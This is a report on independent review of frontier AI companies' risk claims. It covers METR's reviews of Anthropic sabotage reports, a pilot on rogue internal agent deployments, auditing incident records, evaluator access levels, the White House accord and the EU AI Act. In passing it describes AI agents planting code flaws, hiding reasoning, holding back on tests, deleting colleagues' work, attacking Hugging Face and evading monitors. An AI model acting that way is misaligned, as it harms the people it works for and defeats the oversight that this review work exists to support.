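Anthropic argued in a 2025 report that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning unauthorised actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. The report covered nine routes, such as planting hidden flaws in code or corrupting the training data of future models. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers saw the unredacted report, a draft review by another team inside Anthropic and sample data from earlier tests. They also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions their assessment depended on, and asked how it had checked the accuracy of its monitors and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. Anthropic answered in writing and in calls, but METR could not publish the answers to the checklist.

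METR agreed with 14 of the 16 claims it rated and mostly agreed with the other two. Its main objection was to Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR argued that a model may not need to write down a simple thought, such as noticing that it is being tested, so the report's evaluations could have missed such reasoning. METR considered this unlikely in practice, and the point only slightly lowered its confidence. It also rejected some of the supporting evidence. For example, Anthropic had cited the model's vulnerability to prompt injection as a sign of limited ability, but METR thought this showed almost nothing about how well the model handles complex tasks.

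METR's review led Anthropic to change its report. A draft of the review listed 23 issues, six of them significant, while the published version lists 12, three of them significant. Some of the 12 were new, so more than 11 of the original issues were no longer listed. On METR's advice, Anthropic also disclosed that it had shared an estimate of how much more computation it had used to train Opus 4. METR compared the public and unredacted versions of the report and confirmed that Anthropic had marked its deletions accurately.

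When a company improves a report during review, the final version no longer shows what the company first believed. In 2026, METR therefore published separate reviews of the original and revised versions and advised readers to start with the original.

| Review | Subject | Main objection | METR's view of the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | The model might hide simple reasoning | Agreed |
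| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's tests for misbehaviour might miss some of it | Agreed |
| May 2026 | Automation of research by Opus 4.6 or weaker models | The report's evidence did not support its conclusion | Agreed, on other evidence |

METR's May review is the most critical. Anthropic had surveyed its employees about their use of the model, and METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Based on the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because its own evaluations and the model's record since release also supported it.

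In March, METR had also relied on that record, writing that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic had not yet found the transcript of the January intrusion by an early version of Opus 4.6. The intrusion happened in a test, not in public use, so METR's statement was not wrong. But a reviewer who is reassured by the absence of known incidents depends on how well the company has searched for them.

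In October and November, METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 report, according to METR's list of publications. The October reviewers had less material than METR had received a year earlier.

### A pilot with four companies

These reviews begin with the company's own argument. In early 2026, METR tried starting instead from its own question of whether the agents that AI companies use internally could begin a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited chains of thought, and shared private information about how it used and monitored AI.

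METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity for a small rogue deployment but lacked the means to make one very hard to stop. It expected this to change substantially within months. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July show how far agents could organise without anyone stopping them, although they were not a rogue deployment in the strict sense because OpenAI had launched them.

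The companies could not veto the public report, which METR calls a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements. They kept other kinds of control:

- Any company could leave without public notice until it had approved the use of its private information.
- Companies could remove or anonymise private information. The report mentions a deletion only if METR judged it highly relevant to its conclusions.
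- METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim if it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

The option to leave silently matters most because it lets a company abandon a review without having to explain itself. Readers of the report can't tell whether a fifth company began the pilot and withdrew. They also can't learn which of the four companies monitored its agents worst, which a business choosing between coding agents might want to know. METR acknowledges that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

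### Testing whether the record is complete

In October 2026, METR proposed a two-step review. The reviewer first surveys the company's internal record of misbehaviour by its models, then tests whether that record understates the risk. In the branch example, a company's record might contain three reports of agents deleting colleagues' work. A reviewer would want to know whether there were other cases that nobody noticed.

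To survey the record, a reviewer needs the company's incident reports, the alerts from its monitors, and interviews with staff who know how the company handled them. To test whether the record is complete, the reviewer also needs transcripts that no monitor flagged, and preferably access to the models themselves, to see whether they misbehave in situations the record doesn't cover.

One way to estimate what a record leaves out is to compare it with a separate search of the same transcripts. If the two searches are independent,

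total incidents ≈ (incidents in the company's record × incidents the reviewer finds) ÷ incidents found by both.

Suppose the company has recorded 40 incidents, and a reviewer finds 20, of which 10 are in the company's record. Since the record contains half of the incidents the reviewer found, it is estimated to contain about half of all incidents, which would make the total about 80. But the company's monitors and the reviewer's AI analyst may overlook the same incidents, as the studies of correlated errors suggest. The overlap between their findings would then be too large and the estimate too low.

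Reviewers can also attack the monitors that produce the record. METR reported in March 2026 that one of its employees had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research found new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring system in October, also after three weeks. These exercises show that an agent could evade the monitors in some ways, but not that any agent has done so.

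### Three levels of access to a model

Reviewers and companies lack a shared vocabulary for access, so "external testing" can mean a few days of sending prompts or several weeks with a model's parameters. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates what a reviewer can do with the model, what the reviewer learns about it, and how much time the reviewer has. It combines these into three access levels.

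| Level | Access to the model | Information | What the reviewer can find | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send prompts and read outputs, sometimes with the chain of thought | Minimal | Basic vulnerabilities and dangerous abilities that prompts bring out | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Grey-box: limited internal data, such as the probabilities of possible outputs | Substantial | Abilities and weaknesses that need more targeted tests | A significant jump in ability |
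| AL3 | White-box: full access to internal activations, with the ability to train the model further | Comprehensive | Hidden abilities and weaknesses; probably the most accurate picture of risk | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

Suppose an agent writes a particular dangerous command in one of every 1,000 runs from the same prompt. A reviewer with black-box access would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With grey-box access, the reviewer can calculate the command's probability from the probabilities of its tokens. With white-box access, the reviewer can also train the model on a few examples of a task. If the model's score on that task then jumps, it may have been holding back.

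Lack of time limits independent assessment. Charnock and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, while the longest assessments take more than 20 working days.

The levels concern tests of dangerous abilities, so they don't cover whether a reviewer may examine past conduct. A reviewer could have full access to a model's parameters and never read a transcript of the run in which it attacked a real company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo concludes that reviewers need the same access as employees throughout development, though it also hopes to be hired as such a reviewer.

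### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document that uses Trump's preferred term for AI. It asks companies that train and deploy the most capable models to establish four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises:

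| Layer | Who is responsible | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | Teams that run them | Monitor models during training and use, and keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways |
| Internal check | A team inside the company | Check that controls and monitoring work and that the company fixes the problems found |
| External check | An independent auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work |
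| Oversight | An independent committee of the board | Receive reports from everyone above and make sure that the company fixes the problems found |

The external check would cover more than the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, which left OpenAI's safeguards out of its scope. An evaluator who had to judge whether the controls worked would need to ask why staff let the tests continue after the June alert.

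The accord creates no legal duty, however. According to Mascellino, Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, also sums up its terms as "Police yourselves". The signatories accept that writing the measures into law may eventually make sense. A House bill from July 2026, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would provide for federal oversight of frontier AI and includes "Independent Evaluation" in its full name.

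The accord also leaves out many agents. It applies to companies with frontier models, so it doesn't cover an independent project such as OpenHands. Outsiders might examine a model thoroughly without testing it in the harness that a user chooses.

The companies have begun to keep their promises in different ways. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team was receiving "employee-like" access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the September 12 pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give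 outsiders employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the accord, which calls for less than Altman pledged.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes legal duties, but for most systems it relies on the provider's own assessment. Certain uses of AI are high-risk under the Act, including choosing job applicants, assessing creditworthiness and some uses in policing and education. The provider of a high-risk system must show in one of two ways that it meets the Act's requirements before selling it.

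Under internal control, the provider checks its own quality management, technical documentation and development process, then declares that the system complies, without outside involvement. Alternatively, a notified body, which is an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess systems, examines the provider's quality management and documentation. It must run its own tests if the provider's tests don't satisfy it. It can have full access to the training and test data, but can access the trained model and its parameters only after other means have failed.

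Internal control is the rule for nearly all the uses on the Act's high-risk list. But for biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, the provider needs a notified body unless it has fully applied recognised European standards. AI in a product such as a medical device follows the procedure for that product, which often already involves a notified body.

An agent that deletes branches is not on the list, so the Act requires neither kind of assessment for it. The same agent would become high-risk if a company adapted it to rank job applicants. The company would then count as the provider and would normally assess the system itself. It would have to repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. Replacing the agent's model could count as a substantial modification if the first assessment had not allowed for the change and the change affected whether the system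 complies.

These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and both the Parliament and the member states' governments backed new dates of December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models such as Claude and GPT. A voluntary code of practice helps their makers comply. It calls for them to give external evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the word in practical terms. Charnock and colleagues propose their three levels of access as a definition. They match AL1 to what the code calls best practice, AL2 to the state of the art and AL3 to more innovative methods.

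### Who counts as independent

The White House accord doesn't define an independent auditor. Avani Desai considers this its critical gap. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two companies could keep the same promise through assessments of very different quality. A company might hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope so narrow that the report leaves out the main risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of conflicts of interest and outside checks on the quality of their work. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would gain customers from such rules. The gap exists all the same, and the EU has partly filled it by barring notified bodies from helping design the systems they assess or offering consulting that conflicts with their independence. The provider can still choose which notified body to hire.

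In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations propose conditions for the new embedded evaluators. AI companies must not own or govern the evaluator or do other significant business with it. Payment must not depend on the findings, and the evaluator must keep full editorial control. These conditions would rule out some of the terms in METR's earlier work, such as Anthropic's right to veto the October review. Large consulting firms could find the condition on other business hard to meet because they work for many technology companies.

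Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate, but such a rule does not cover personal conflicts of interest. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges (2026) quotes this disclosure in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and argues that the standards for financial auditors would probably force METR to withdraw. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that other critics distrust some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Friends at a company might make a reviewer too lenient, while a prior belief that AI is dangerous might make a reviewer too harsh.

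Authority is a more basic problem. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that a bank can't dismiss its supervisor, whereas Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR itself has said that the need for good relations shaped the design of its pilot, including the silent exit, and led it to contest fewer deletions.

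The published reviews are evidence against the stronger claim that METR can't be a meaningful check. METR said publicly that one of Anthropic's reports did not support its conclusion, and Anthropic kept working with METR and later gave it more access. But METR agreed with the overall conclusion in each of the three reviews in the table, so these cases don't show how Anthropic would react if METR found a model too dangerous to use. A legal right of access would protect the reviewer in that situation. A public promise of access would protect it less, though people would notice if the company broke it.

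### Secrecy, cost, delay and too few auditors

Companies have reasons to limit what outsiders see and publish. Anthropic says some of its safety information could help attackers or competitors, but that evaluators can examine it and share their reasoned conclusions with the public. A reviewer with more access is also a more attractive target. In 2026, attackers stole a METR key for public models and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage the risk with temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and interfaces that let a reviewer study a model without copying it.

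Secret reviews are harder to trust because readers can't check the evidence and have to rely on the reviewer. Government review doesn't remove this problem. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, has agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI that let it test models before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). But the White House decided to share the details of its framework for vetting new models only with selected companies, Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Customers can learn very little from a model passing a test if nobody outside knows what the test covers.

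Outside review also takes money and staff time. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it can pay for much of its own work. A small agent developer could hardly afford even the model credits that OpenAI gave the Hugging Face investigators. Desai warns that assessments too expensive for smaller developers would leave gaps in the market. One response is to match the depth of a review to the risk, as the three access levels do.

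Shortening a review to avoid delaying a release can cause reviewers to miss problems. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found this tension in a proposed framework that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release. Developers could release a model anyway if CAISI missed its deadline, and CAISI could not block a release even if it finished on time. The requirement would therefore be effective only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to meet its deadline.

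Reviews of agents also go out of date quickly. Anthropic changed Claude Code's auto mode so much between March and November 2026 that a certificate from March would have described a different product by November. Desai cites a new scheme from the accountants' body AICPA and the certification company AIUC that combines a conventional audit of controls with technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter.

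Few organisations can do this work. By late 2026, METR was reviewing Anthropic's risk reports, embedding a team there and working with OpenAI. It was also investigating Anthropic's four incidents, preparing to examine AISI's, and tentatively planning another round of its pilot. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff to check even Anthropic. Relying on one group also means a weakness in its methods could affect the reviews of several companies. In its open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks each company to bring in several evaluators with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements.

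Governments could train and license private auditors or do the audits themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology says a market of private assessors would have to start from nothing. It suggests that a government team could be faster and more independent, with only about five leading AI companies to examine. That argument works for the companies that train frontier models but is weaker for agents, because thousands of businesses can combine those models with their own tools and permissions, and no single agency could examine each combination.
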